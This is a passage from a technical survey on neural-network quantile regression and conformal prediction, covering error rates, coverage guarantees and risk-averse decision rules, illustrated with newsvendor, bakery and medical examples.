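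The exponent comes from bumps too small for a sample to reveal. If the feature space is divided into cells of width ε, a function with smoothness β can rise or dip by about ε^β inside one cell and return to its former course. Each cell holds about n·ε^p cases, and no method can reliably tell a rise from a dip when ε^(2β) · n·ε^p is about 1, which gives ε = n^(−1/(2β + p)). Any method will therefore guess wrong in a good share of the cells, causing excess risk of order ε^(2β) = n^(−2β/(2β + p)). With 10,000 cases, β = 2 and p = 10, each cell spans about half the range of every feature and holds only some 14 cases.

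Older smoothing methods can reach the rate in the lower bound, so the bound does not show that networks are better than other methods. The statistician Charles Stone derived the same rate for estimating averages in 1982. The theoretical case for networks depends on the target having more structure.

### Why a hidden simple structure matters

Han and colleagues show that the high-probability rate becomes n^(−β/(2β + 1)) when the true quantile depends on the ten features only through one weighted combination, such as an index of weather and price. With β = 2 the rate is n^(−2/5), so halving the bound takes about 6 times as much data instead of 128 times as much. The user does not need to know the combination, because the early layers of the network can learn it.

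More generally, the target may be a chain of functions, each with only a few inputs. *Deep Quantile Regression* (Shen, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) analyses such compositions, which include sums of separate functions of each feature. For these, the rate depends on the number of inputs t of a component instead of the number of features p, and the component with the lowest ratio β/t sets the overall rate. Madrid Padilla, Tansey and Chen also proved nearly minimax rates for compositions, and they note that wavelets, a classical smoothing method, do not achieve such rates there.

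The table gives the factor by which the data must grow to halve the excess risk bound when β = 2, ignoring logarithmic factors. The middle column uses the rate without density conditions, and the last column uses the sharper rate.

| What the true quantile depends on | Without density conditions | Sharper rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 features in any smooth way | 4,096 | 64 |
| 10 features in any smooth way | 128 | 11 |
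| 10 features, through smooth functions of at most 4 inputs | 16 | 4 |
| 10 features, through one combination | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Many features can also depend mostly on a few underlying facts, as a day's twenty-four hourly temperatures do. Shen and colleagues show that if the features stay close to a low-dimensional surface, the rate for their non-crossing network depends on an effective dimension instead of the number of features. They also show that forcing the quantiles into the right order does not slow the rate. Luo and colleagues prove that smoothing the pinball loss does not slow it either, provided the bandwidth shrinks fast enough as n grows.

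### Rates are not numbers

The table leaves out logarithmic factors, which can make the bounds grow with n up to very large sample sizes. Han and colleagues' high-probability bound contains the factor (log n)². With β = 2 and p = 10, the product (log n)² · n^(−1/7) rises until n reaches about 1.2 million cases and then falls. The bound for the non-crossing network contains (log n)⁷, and with the same β and p it starts to fall at about 44 billion cases.

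The constants are larger still. For β = 2 and p = 10, Han and colleagues' bound on the approximation error is

7,200 · max(b, h) · B · m^(−0.4),

where B limits the size of the quantile function and its slopes. A vendor who always stocks nothing has an excess cost of at most max(b, h) · B. The bound improves on this rule only when m exceeds 4.4 billion, and if m grows with n as the theorem prescribes, that takes about 10²⁷ cases. The smallest network that the theorem covers for this problem has 254 hidden layers of 45,600 units each.

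Real networks may do better than these bounds, because the proofs have to cover the worst function in the class and their constants are not tuned to be small. A user therefore cannot estimate a network's actual error by putting the size of a data set into such a bound. The theorems are better evidence of which features make a problem hard and how the need for data grows with them.

Some of the older theorems also concern networks that few people train. For their minimax rates, Madrid Padilla and colleagues require most weights to be zero and all to lie between −1 and 1. For ordinary fully connected networks, they prove only that the squared error is at most an approximation error plus a term that falls like n^(−1/2). Later proofs, including those of Han and colleagues, drop both restrictions and keep the fast rate, with constants that grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the number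 of features.

### From a low cost to an accurate quantile

A bound on the excess risk is enough for a newsvendor, who wants low cost. A bank that reports its value-at-risk needs the quantile itself, and a forecast can have low excess risk while being far from the quantile. Suppose a bakery sells at most 60 loaves on nine days in ten, and on the tenth day a hotel's order raises the total to at least 150. Every stock level between 60 and 150 has the same expected pinball loss at τ = 0.9. The quantile is 60 by definition, but a network that outputs 140 has zero excess risk.

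The density condition rules this out. At a given x, a forecast that misses the true quantile by Δ has the excess pinball loss

e(Δ) = ∫₀^Δ [F(q_τ(x) + t | x) − τ] dt.

Suppose the density of the outcome is at least c everywhere within a distance a of the quantile. The integrand then grows at least as fast as c·t over that distance, so the excess loss e(Δ) is at least c·Δ²/2 when |Δ| ≤ a, and at least c·a·|Δ|/2 when |Δ| is larger. If the error is no larger than a, an excess loss of e therefore implies an error of at most √(2e/c).

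*Optimal Kernel Quantile Learning with Random Features* (2024), which studies kernel methods rather than neural networks, compares several versions of the condition on the density. Some earlier work required the density to stay above a positive constant at all quantile levels and all feature values. No normal distribution satisfies this, because its density goes to zero in both tails. The weaker versions restrict the density only near the quantile being estimated, which is enough to make the expected loss curve upward around the true quantile.

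Even the weaker version is hard to satisfy far out in the tail. In the steady shop, where demand has a standard deviation of 10, the density at the 0.9 quantile is 0.0176 per unit, so an excess pinball loss of 0.01 corresponds to a forecast about 1.1 units off. At the 0.99 quantile the density is 0.0027, and the same excess loss corresponds to an error of about 2.7 units. The lower limit c must also hold for every x, so the shop with the most spread-out demand determines the constant for the whole chain. If the density near the quantile is almost zero for even a few feature values, c is close to zero and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

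For a fixed level, a low density increases the constant in the error bound but does not change the convergence rate. Luo and colleagues state that the constant in their bound is inversely proportional to c, and their simulations are consistent with this. In one setting with five features, the mean squared error of the unsmoothed network at level 0.95 was 12.7 times that at the median with 1,000 cases, and 11.5 times with 10,000. Both errors fell by a factor of between four and five from the smaller sample to the larger. The theorems do not cover a level that moves towards 1 as the data grow.

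The outcome's distribution far from the quantile matters little, because replacing a forecast a by a forecast b changes the pinball loss by at most |a − b|, however extreme the outcome. Madrid Padilla and colleagues therefore allow errors with very heavy tails. In the 2021 analysis by Shen, Jiao and colleagues, heavy tails do slow the rate, and if the outcome has a finite variance but no higher moments, the exponent is half what it would be for light tails. The expected-shortfall paper disputes that this slowdown is real and obtains the full rate without any assumption about the outcome's moments. The slower rate seems to come from the earlier proof, which cuts off extreme outcomes and then has to account for what it removed.

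### Data that arrive in sequence

Sales records are a time series, and today's demand often depends on yesterday's. Han and colleagues extend their high-probability bound to such data without requiring the process to be stable over time. The bound for T past periods has the same form as before, with T in place of n, plus a term 2D, where

For each network in the class, consider the difference equal to its expected cost in the next period, given the past, minus the average of its expected costs in past periods, each given its own past. D is the largest such difference over all networks in the class.

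The discrepancy D is zero for independent draws from one distribution. It is at most a constant times the total variation distance between the next period's distribution and the mixture of the past periods' distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. A longer record does not by itself reduce D.

The term can be loose. Suppose mean demand in the steady shop has always been 100 and will be 110 tomorrow because a competitor has closed. With b = 9 and h = 1, the old stock level of 112.8 costs about 12.7 more than the new best level of 122.8. But the discrepancy is largest for a network that stocks nothing, because each of the ten extra units of demand adds 9 to its cost. So D is 90, and the bound adds 180 when the best possible cost is less than 18 a day.

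Larger networks raise D because the maximum is over more functions. The result also holds if training gives more weight to recent periods or to the same day of the week, with D redefined to match. Good weights may well reduce the discrepancy, but nobody can compute it in advance because it depends on the distribution of a future period.

### What the theorems take for granted

All these results concern the network with the lowest training loss in its class. Ordinary training does not find this network, and early stopping deliberately ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. Han and colleagues call the gap in loss the optimisation error and leave it out of their bounds, because it depends on the optimiser, the starting weights and the stopping rule in ways that are hard to cover in a single analysis. If the final training loss is η above the minimum, the middle bracket in the decomposition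 is at most η, and the excess risk bound grows by η. But η is unknown because the minimum is unknown.

The theorems also require far more cases than weights. The general bound of Luo and colleagues applies when the number of cases exceeds a large multiple of the product of the number of layers, the number of weights and the logarithm of the number of units. One network in their simulations has five hidden layers of 70 units and about 20,000 weights. Even without the large multiple, the condition requires roughly 600,000 cases for this network. They trained it on at most 10,000, so the theorem does not cover its good performance in those simulations.

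Smoothness is another assumption that users cannot check. The prescribed network size depends on β, and a finite sample cannot reveal how many derivatives an unknown function has. Han and colleagues suggest β = 1 as a cautious choice that covers many common demand models, but with ten features, the factor by which the sample must grow to halve the high-probability bound then rises from 128 to 4,096. They also assume that the features vary continuously. Shop names and days of the week do not, so strictly the theorem would apply separately to each combination of shop and weekday, using only that group's data.

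Finally, the theorems bound only the average error over cases. Suppose the mean squared error of a chain's forecasts is 1 and one small shop supplies 1% of the records. The forecasts for that shop could be 10 units off every day if all the others were perfect. A small enough bound on the largest error at any x would rule this out, but the expected-shortfall paper describes convergence rates for that error in neural networks as an open question.

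## Theorems on coverage, on average and case by case

A coverage guarantee is weaker than a bound on estimation error, because a forecast can cover the right share of outcomes while being far from the true quantile. About a hundred held-out cases are enough to guarantee coverage at level 0.9 for any network, however poorly trained, as long as future cases resemble past ones. But this guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases, and extending it to particular kinds of case is much harder.

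### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression, introduced by Romano and colleagues, combines quantile regression with conformal prediction. For a single upper quantile at level τ, the procedure has four steps.

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit the quantile network q̂ on the training set alone.
3. For each calibration case, compute the error Eᵢ = Yᵢ − q̂(Xᵢ), which is positive when the outcome exceeded the forecast.
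4. Round (n + 1)τ up to a whole number k, and find the k-th smallest of the n errors, E₍ₖ₎. The corrected forecast for any x is q̂(x) + E₍ₖ₎.

With 99 calibration cases and τ = 0.9, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3 loaves, the network has been forecasting too low, and every forecast rises by 3. If it is −2, every forecast falls by 2.

For an interval between a lower and an upper quantile, the error of a case is the larger of q̂_lo(X) − Y and Y − q̂_hi(X). This is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, with a minus sign if the outcome lies inside. Both ends then move outwards by the k-th smallest error, or inwards if that error is negative. A variant corrects the two ends separately, which controls the miss rate on each side but usually gives wider intervals.

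The proof of marginal coverage needs only the ranks of the errors. Let Eₙ₊₁ be the error of the uncorrected network on a new case. The new outcome is at or below the corrected forecast exactly when Eₙ₊₁ ≤ E₍ₖ₎. Treat the trained network as fixed. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so are their n + 1 errors, and when no two errors are equal, Eₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at most E₍ₖ₎ exactly when its rank among all n + 1 errors is at most k. Therefore

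P(Y ≤ q̂(X) + E₍ₖ₎) = k/(n + 1),

which is at least τ and less than τ + 1/(n + 1). Ties between errors can only raise the probability. In the example it is 90/100, exactly 90%.

The extra 1 in n + 1 accounts for the new case. With 100 calibration cases, the 90th smallest error would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the procedure uses the 91st. The number of calibration cases also limits how extreme a level the method can handle. For τ = 0.999 and fewer than 999 calibration cases, k exceeds n, and the only forecast that keeps the guarantee is infinity.

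The argument does not depend on the network's size, its architecture or how close training came to the minimum of the loss. But the calibration cases must play no part in training, including early stopping and the choice between candidate networks. Otherwise the network's errors on them tend to be smaller than its errors on new cases.

The usefulness of the forecasts still depends on the quality of the network. The correction adds the same amount for every x, so all the differences between cases come from the network. If the network gives both of the chain's shops the same number, the correction cannot even out their coverage. When the network does track the spread of the outcomes, the intervals can be much narrower. Romano and colleagues tested this on simulated data whose spread varied with the feature, using random forests instead of neural networks. Conformal intervals of constant width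 and conformalized quantile intervals both covered about 91% of outcomes, but the average width was 2.91 for the first and 1.99 for the second.

### The coverage of the one rule in use

The 90% in the example is marginal coverage. The coverage of a company's corrected rule depends on which 99 cases are in its calibration set.

If the errors are continuous, the distribution of that coverage is known exactly. Let G be the distribution function of the network's errors on new cases. The corrected rule covers a share G(E₍₉₀₎) of them. The values G(E₁), …, G(E₉₉) are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, so the coverage is the 90th smallest of 99 such draws. It therefore follows the Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.9 and standard deviation √(0.9 · 0.1/101), or about 0.030. The company's coverage falls below 90% for 46% of calibration sets, below 85% for 6%, and below 80% for about one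 in 375.

Angelopoulos and colleagues state the general result. For independent draws from one distribution, and with τ(n + 1) a whole number, the coverage follows a Beta(τ(n + 1), α(n + 1)) distribution, and ties can only improve it. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the marginal guarantee as control of the mean of this distribution alone, while its lower tail determines how often a calibration set is bad. An earlier and simpler bound comes from Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the miss rate is at most

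α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The table compares this bound with the exact Beta calculation for τ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05.

| Calibration cases | Error used for the shift | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage reached by 95% of calibration sets | Vovk's simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90th smallest | 3.0 points | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 0.95 points | 88.4% | 86.1% |
| 9,999 | 9,000th smallest | 0.30 points | 89.5% | 88.8% |

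A user who wants at least 90% coverage from the rule in use can choose a larger error for the shift. With 99 cases, the 95th smallest error gives coverage of at least 90% for 97.5% of calibration sets. Average coverage then rises to 95%, which means holding more stock than necessary on most days. This kind of guarantee is older than conformal prediction. Bian and Barber trace it to Samuel Wilks's 1941 work on tolerance limits, which are ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated probability.

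Measuring coverage adds further noise. Suppose the company checks its rule on 100 further days. According to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), the observed coverage then follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which reflects random variation in both the calibration set and the test days. Its standard deviation here is 4.2 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 84% would not be evidence of a fault in the method.

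Vovk's experiment with a spam filter shows this kind of variation. Over eight random splits of the same 4,601 messages, with 999 messages for calibration and 1,000 for testing, the error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% against a target of 5%. The standard deviation should be about one percentage point, so 7.7% is rather high. Vovk remarks that other random splits usually gave fewer errors.

Setting cases aside for calibration leaves fewer for training. Full conformal prediction is one of several methods that avoid this loss. It adds the new case to the data with a guessed outcome, refits the model, and keeps the guess if its error is not among the largest. It repeats this for every possible outcome, which is infeasible for a large network. It has the same marginal guarantee as the split method, but Bian and Barber proved that it has no training-conditional guarantee. Their proof constructs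 a contrived fitting algorithm that, whenever the features vary continuously, produces almost no coverage on a share of data sets that approaches α as the sample grows. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) cites later work that restores a training-conditional guarantee for algorithms whose output changes little when one data point changes, a property that is hard to verify for a neural network.

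CV+, an alternative that needs less computation, divides the data into K parts of m cases and trains K models, each on all but one part. Bian and Barber show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its miss rate is at most 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m). For 10,000 cases in ten parts, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 30%, whereas Vovk's bound for a single calibration set of 1,000 cases is 14%. In practice CV+ usually covers at close to the intended rate, but the simple split has a much stronger guarantee for the one model a company will use.

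### When the future differs from the calibration set

Demand changes with seasons, prices and competitors, so the new case may not be exchangeable with the old ones. For a fixed rule, coverage is the probability that the outcome stays at or below the forecast, so a change in the distribution can reduce it by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. For the steady shop, this distance is 0.383 when mean demand rises from 100 to 110. The coverage of the old stock level could therefore fall from 90% to as low as 51.7%, though it actually falls to 61%.

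One remedy applies under covariate shift, where the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the outcome given the features does not. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration error by w(x), the ratio of the new feature density to the old one at that case's x. The shift applied to the predicted quantile is then the smallest error e for which the weights of all errors up to e add up to at least τ times the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. If w is known, marginal coverage under the new feature distribution is again at least τ.

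Suppose half of the chain's calibration records come from steady shops and half from volatile ones, but volatile shops will supply 80% of future cases. Errors from volatile shops then get weight 1.6 and those from steady shops 0.4. Without the weights, the single stock level of 125.8 would cover only 84.3% of future cases. With the weights and a large calibration set, the level rises to 134.5 and overall coverage returns to 90%. Volatile shops still run out on 12.5% of days, because the guarantee still holds only on average across shops.

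The method needs the ratio w, which users often have to estimate from the features of new cases. It also needs calibration cases like the new ones, because if the new features are very rare in the calibration set, the new case carries most of the total weight and the forecast becomes infinite. If demand rises while every recorded feature stays the same, w equals 1 everywhere, so the weights do not correct for a change in the outcome itself.

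For changes of an arbitrary and unknown kind, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points to an online method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021. It adjusts the target level after each outcome. Let a_t be the miss rate the forecaster aims for on day t, and let m_t be 1 if the outcome exceeded the forecast that day and 0 otherwise. The next target is

a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(α − m_t).

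With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the target by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005. If the target falls below 0, the forecast is infinite and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the forecast is minus infinity and always misses. The target therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T days gives

average miss rate − α = (a₁ − a_{T+1})/(γT).

With a starting value of a₁ = 0.1, the miss rate over 365 days exceeds 10% by at most (0.1 + 0.05)/(0.05 · 365), or about 0.8 percentage points. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent chose day by day, because the argument uses no probability.

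In return, the guarantee covers only the average over the stream. The bound allows 39 misses in the year, and all of them could fall on Saturdays. A forecaster could meet the target by forecasting infinity on nine days and minus infinity on the tenth. The method is useful because it corrects a sensible forecast, but the theorem does not guarantee that the forecast is sensible.

### Why exact conditional coverage is out of reach

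None of these guarantees rules out poor coverage for some group of cases. Conditional coverage would, but Vovk proved that no useful method can achieve it without assumptions about the distribution, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a closely related result at about the same time. If the features vary continuously, any method with conditional coverage of 1 − α for every possible distribution of the data gives a prediction set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every x. Barber and colleagues state the result in terms of expected length, which is infinite.

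The idea of the proof is easiest to see for an upper quantile. Suppose α = 0.1 and, for the bakery's data, the method forecasts at most 500 loaves with probability 0.11 at every x in some region. Let R be a part of that region into which a new case falls with probability one in a million. With 1,000 cases of data, there is a 99.9% chance that none lies in R.

A second bakery could have identical demand outside R but always 501 loaves inside it. The two bakeries would produce the same data at least 99.9% of the time, so for x in R the method still forecasts at most 500 with probability at least 0.109. Every such forecast is a miss at the second bakery, so the miss rate in R is above 0.1, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any number in place of 500, so the forecast must be infinite with probability at least 0.9. Vovk's proof for two-sided intervals spreads the outcomes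 in R evenly over a range far longer than the interval, so the interval misses most of them wherever it lies.

The probability 1 − α in the theorem cannot be any larger. When α = 0.1, for example, a rule that ignores the data and forecasts infinity with probability 0.9 and minus infinity otherwise has conditional coverage of exactly 90%.

The argument fails if some value of the features has positive probability, as when the features are a shop's name and the day of the week. With enough Saturday records for a given shop, a method can calibrate on those records alone. The argument also fails if the distribution cannot jump between neighbouring cases. The theorems on estimation error rule out such jumps with a smoothness condition, which the second bakery violates. Under smoothness conditions of this kind, conditional coverage is achievable in the limit of unlimited data.

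The theorem shows that a method with finite forecasts fails for some distribution, and that the data alone cannot exclude that distribution. It does not imply that a quantile network has poor conditional coverage on any actual data set. Much applied work therefore tries to improve conditional coverage without proving it. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists approaches that include better base models, weights on the calibration cases and estimates of the full conditional density.

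Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to weaken the requirement to coverage of 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without naming the subgroups in advance. A crude way to achieve this is to keep the overall miss rate at or below αδ. The miss rate within a group of share δ is then at most αδ/δ = α, even if all the misses fall in that group. With α = δ = 0.1, this means asking for 99% marginal coverage.

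The theorem shows that, for continuous features, no distribution-free method can give intervals that are substantially shorter on average. For normal outcomes with a constant spread, the 99% interval is 57% wider than the 90% interval. A user would accept this extra width in every case to protect against groups that may not exist.

### Coverage within named groups

Coverage is much easier to guarantee within groups that the user names in advance. If the groups do not overlap, the method computes a separate shift for each one from that group's own calibration cases. The proof by ranks then applies inside each group, so coverage there is at least τ and, without ties, at most τ + 1/(n_g + 1), where n_g is the number of calibration cases in group g. The chain would therefore compute a separate shift for each shop, which corrects the uneven coverage even if the network ignores the shop's name.

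Calibrating each group separately takes more data. Each group's coverage varies from one calibration set to the next according to its own Beta distribution, and Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases. Two shops, seven weekdays and rain or no rain make 28 groups, so 99 calibration cases for each would take 2,772 records, and more if rain is rare.

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, applied this method to a survey of 15,656 people's use of medical services, with neural networks as the base models and a target coverage of 90%. Conformal intervals of constant width covered 92.0% of non-white and 87.1% of white respondents. Correcting each group separately brought both to within half a percentage point of 90%, as the theorem requires.

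Conformalized quantile regression with a single correction already covered 90.5% of one group and 89.4% of the other. The quantile network had learned most of the difference between the groups, though nothing guaranteed that it would. Training one network on everyone and calibrating each group separately gave slightly shorter intervals than training a separate network for each group, with an average length of 3.10 rather than 3.20 for white respondents.

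Overlapping groups are harder to handle, because one person may be both under 25 and diabetic. Barber and colleagues let the user specify a large family of groups, such as all balls in the feature space, where a ball contains the cases within some distance of a centre. Their method computes a threshold for every group that contains x and has enough calibration cases, then uses the largest threshold. Coverage then holds in every group in the family whose share is at least δ.

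The width of the intervals depends on the richness of the family, which Barber and colleagues measure by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. For balls in ten dimensions, the VC dimension is 11. Their result on efficient intervals requires the VC dimension to be well below δn/(log n)², which is 11.8 for δ = 0.1 and 10,000 calibration cases. With ten features, 10,000 cases are therefore too few for that result to apply. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, add that the method can be computationally infeasible and that its intervals can be much too wide.

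### Coverage over a class of reweightings

Gibbs and colleagues start from another way of writing conditional coverage. Let C be 1 if the new outcome lies at or below the corrected forecast and 0 otherwise. Conditional coverage of exactly τ at almost every x is equivalent to

E[f(X)(C − τ)] = 0 for every function f of the features.

If f is 1 for every x, this is marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it is coverage in that group. If f is a non-negative weight, it is coverage after a covariate shift that multiplies the density of the features by f, up to a constant. The impossibility theorem rules out a useful guarantee for all f at once, so Gibbs and colleagues seek the guarantee only when f is a weighted sum of d functions that the user chooses.

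The method replaces the constant shift with a function g(x) from the chosen class. It fits g to the calibration errors and the error of the new case by minimising the pinball loss at level τ. Since the new case's error is unknown, the program in principle tries every possible value and keeps the outcomes whose error is at or below the fitted g. Unlike full conformal prediction, which would refit the network for each value, it refits only a small linear quantile regression. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for this.

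The guarantee follows from the condition for a minimum. If g minimises the total loss, a small change of g in the direction of any f in the class cannot reduce it. Apart from cases where g passes exactly through an error, this means

Σ f(Xᵢ)(Cᵢ − τ) = 0,

where the sum runs over all n + 1 cases, and Cᵢ is 1 if the error of case i is at most g(Xᵢ). The fit treats the new case like all the others, so its expected contribution is one (n + 1)-th of the whole sum, which is zero. For a constant f, this is the counting property of linear quantile regression, which covers only the data used in the fit. Including the new case in the fit removes that weakness.

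The cases that g passes through exactly add an error, which can only increase coverage for non-negative f. For a collection of groups that may overlap, coverage in a group lies between τ and τ plus

(number of groups)/((n + 1) · share of that group).

The chain's two shops, seven weekdays and two kinds of weather form 11 overlapping groups. With 999 calibration cases, coverage on Saturdays lies between 90% and 97.7%. A version that adds a random element to the forecast achieves exactly 90%. But the guarantee does not extend to combinations of these groups, so the volatile shop may still run out too often on wet Saturdays.

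The probability in this guarantee also averages over calibration sets. An earlier method fits the same regression without the new case and controls coverage for the particular calibration set used, but its error bound shrinks only as (d log n/n)^(1/4), compared with d/n for Gibbs and colleagues. In their simulations with 10 or 20 calibration cases for each of the d functions, the regression without the new case had coverage noticeably below the target, while their method stayed close to it.

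The impossibility theorem applies again when the class is too rich. If d is at least n + 1, the regression can fit every error exactly, and the prediction set becomes the whole line. For richer classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty of strength λ on the roughness of g. For smooth weight functions f, coverage then differs from τ by a term proportional to λ, which the method can estimate from the data. Coverage is therefore not 90% for every f, but the user gets an estimate of what it is for each.

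The user must still choose the class before seeing the shift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls this a drawback because the right class is rarely known, and adds that the stronger guarantee can make the prediction sets larger.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to weights that depend on the outcome as well as the features, which covers some changes in demand that the features do not capture. With high probability, its bound holds for the particular calibration set used. The bound is loose for small groups because it divides the error by the group's share of the population. With 10,000 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, one of its three terms alone is 5 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population and 53 for a group that makes up a twentieth.

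### Control of the average size of the miss rate

All of these methods require the user to say where coverage matters. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, instead limit how unevenly the misses may fall over the whole feature space. Let α(x) be the miss rate at x. Marginal coverage limits the average of α(x) to α. Conditional coverage limits its maximum. Between the two lies a limit on the average of a power,

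E[α(X)ᵏ] ≤ αᵏ,

which becomes stricter as k grows. With k = 2, a few high miss rates count for more than many low ones. In the chain's pooled example, the miss rates of 0.5% and 19.5% have a mean of 10%, but the square root of their mean square is 13.8%, so the pooled stock level would fail the test at α = 0.1.

For continuous features, this target is still too demanding. Estimating the square of a miss rate takes two outcomes at the same x, and the data contain only one. Lee and Ren therefore smooth the miss rate, replacing α(x) with an average over cases near x and giving closer cases more weight. Their method draws random centres in the feature space and assigns two calibration cases to each. It then raises a common threshold until pairs in which both outcomes exceed their forecasts are rare enough, with each pair weighted by its closeness to the centre. The resulting bound on the mean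 square of the smoothed miss rate holds for any distribution and any sample size.

For α = 0.1 and k = 2, the bound implies that the smoothed miss rate is at least 20% with probability at most (0.1/0.2)² = 25%, over the random draw of the data and the place. For k = 3, that probability is at most 12.5%. This guarantee is much weaker than conditional coverage, and it does not identify the places with high miss rates.

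The threshold is also the same for every x, so the method raises coverage for the worst-covered cases by widening the sets for everyone. If the smoothing keeps the two shops separate, the pooled stock level has to rise from 125.8 to 132.2. The volatile shop then runs out on 14% of days instead of 19.5%, while the steady shop, which needed only 112.8, holds even more surplus.

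## Theorems on decisions that must avoid a bad outcome with a set probability

Coverage is a property of predicted outcomes, but people who act on forecasts care about the results of their actions. A baker may want a stock level whose cost exceeds a stated figure on at most one day in ten, and a doctor may want treatments that work acceptably for at least 95% of patients. They can get a limit of this kind from any prediction set with valid coverage. The limit holds only on average over cases, and it can fail when an optimiser searches a network's predicted quantiles for the best decision.

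### Acting on the worst case in a set

Let u(a, y) be the utility of action a when the outcome is y, a number that is higher for better results. A decision rule a(x) chooses an action for each value of the features, and a floor ν(x) is the utility that the user wants to count on. The requirement is

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose C(x) is a prediction set with marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, such as the interval between two corrected quantiles. The max-min rule finds the worst utility of each action inside C(x) and chooses the action for which this worst utility is highest. That utility becomes the floor. The proof takes two lines:

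If Y lies in C(X), then u(a(X), Y) is at least the lowest utility of a(X) inside C(X), which is ν(X).

The utility therefore reaches the floor with probability at least P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

With a poor network, the sets are wide and the floors low.

For costs, the guarantee sets a ceiling instead of a floor. Demand in the steady shop lies between 83.55 and 116.45 on nine days in ten. With b = 9 and h = 1, a stock of q costs at most 9 · (116.45 − q) on those days if demand is above q, and at most q − 83.55 if it is below. The larger of these bounds is smallest at q = 113.2, where both equal 29.6, so the shop pays more than 29.6 on at most one day in ten. This stock level is close to the newsvendor's 112.8 but, unlike the newsvendor's, depends on α. At α = 0.02, the same rule gives a stock of 118.6 units and a ceiling of 41.9.

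### In what sense the rule is optimal

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider a decision maker who knows only the sets and their marginal coverage. They prove that if α is below 0.5, no other rule based on the sets guarantees a higher average floor than the max-min rule against the worst distribution consistent with that coverage.

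The other result compares this decision maker with one who knows the whole distribution. With the right sets, the max-min rule achieves the highest average floor that any rule can achieve. To see why, take the best possible rule a* with its floor ν*, and let C(x) contain every outcome y for which u(a*(x), y) ≥ ν*(x). These sets have coverage of at least 1 − α because a* meets the safety requirement. Inside them, the worst utility of a* is at least ν*, so the max-min rule does at least as well. Someone who wants the highest average utility needs the full conditional distribution rather than a set, as Simeone (2026) explains in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*.

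The best sets have coverage that varies from case to case. Kiyani and colleagues' method, risk-averse calibration, estimates how much each case's floor would fall if its coverage rose slightly, and gives more coverage to the cases where the floor would fall least. A single number sets the trade-off between floor and coverage, and the method chooses it on calibration data so that the safety requirement holds for any distribution.

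Kiyani and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The network gives each diagnosis a probability, and a prediction set is a list of diagnoses. The possible actions are no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests, with utilities from 0 to 10. No action scores 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while further tests score 4 and 8. Suppose the network gives a patient a 70% chance of being healthy and a 30% chance of having COVID-19. No action has the higher expected utility, 7 against 5.2. But if the prediction set consists of both diagnoses, the worst case is 0 for no action and 4 for further tests, so further tests are the max-min choice.

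In the experiment, a rule that maximised expected utility under calibrated probabilities chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Risk-averse calibration with α = 0.02 reduced this to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations, the method with α = 0.05 recommended 75% fewer films that users had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and average utility fell by 15%. A chatbot supplied the utilities, so these results are little evidence of how large the gains would be in real clinics.

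### Why the floor is only an average

The method can leave the hardest cases with the least protection, because it gives more coverage where doing so raises the ceiling least. Suppose the chain applies the best sets to its two shops and wants the lowest average ceiling on cost with 90% coverage overall. At the same coverage, each extra point raises the ceiling three times as much in the volatile shop as in the steady one. The optimum therefore gives the steady shop 95.9% coverage and the volatile shop 84.1%. The average ceiling falls from 59.2 to 56.4, but the volatile shop's cost exceeds its ceiling on 16% of days.

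The same can happen between actions. Suppose a hospital's rule recommends surgery for 5% of patients and a mild drug for the rest. If outcomes fall below the floor for 1% of the drug patients and 80% of the surgery patients, the overall failure rate is 4.95%, so the rule is safe at α = 0.05. A surgeon who relied on the 95% guarantee would be badly misled, because it holds on average over all patients and not for surgery patients alone.

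Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the floor to hold separately for each action:

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a) ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

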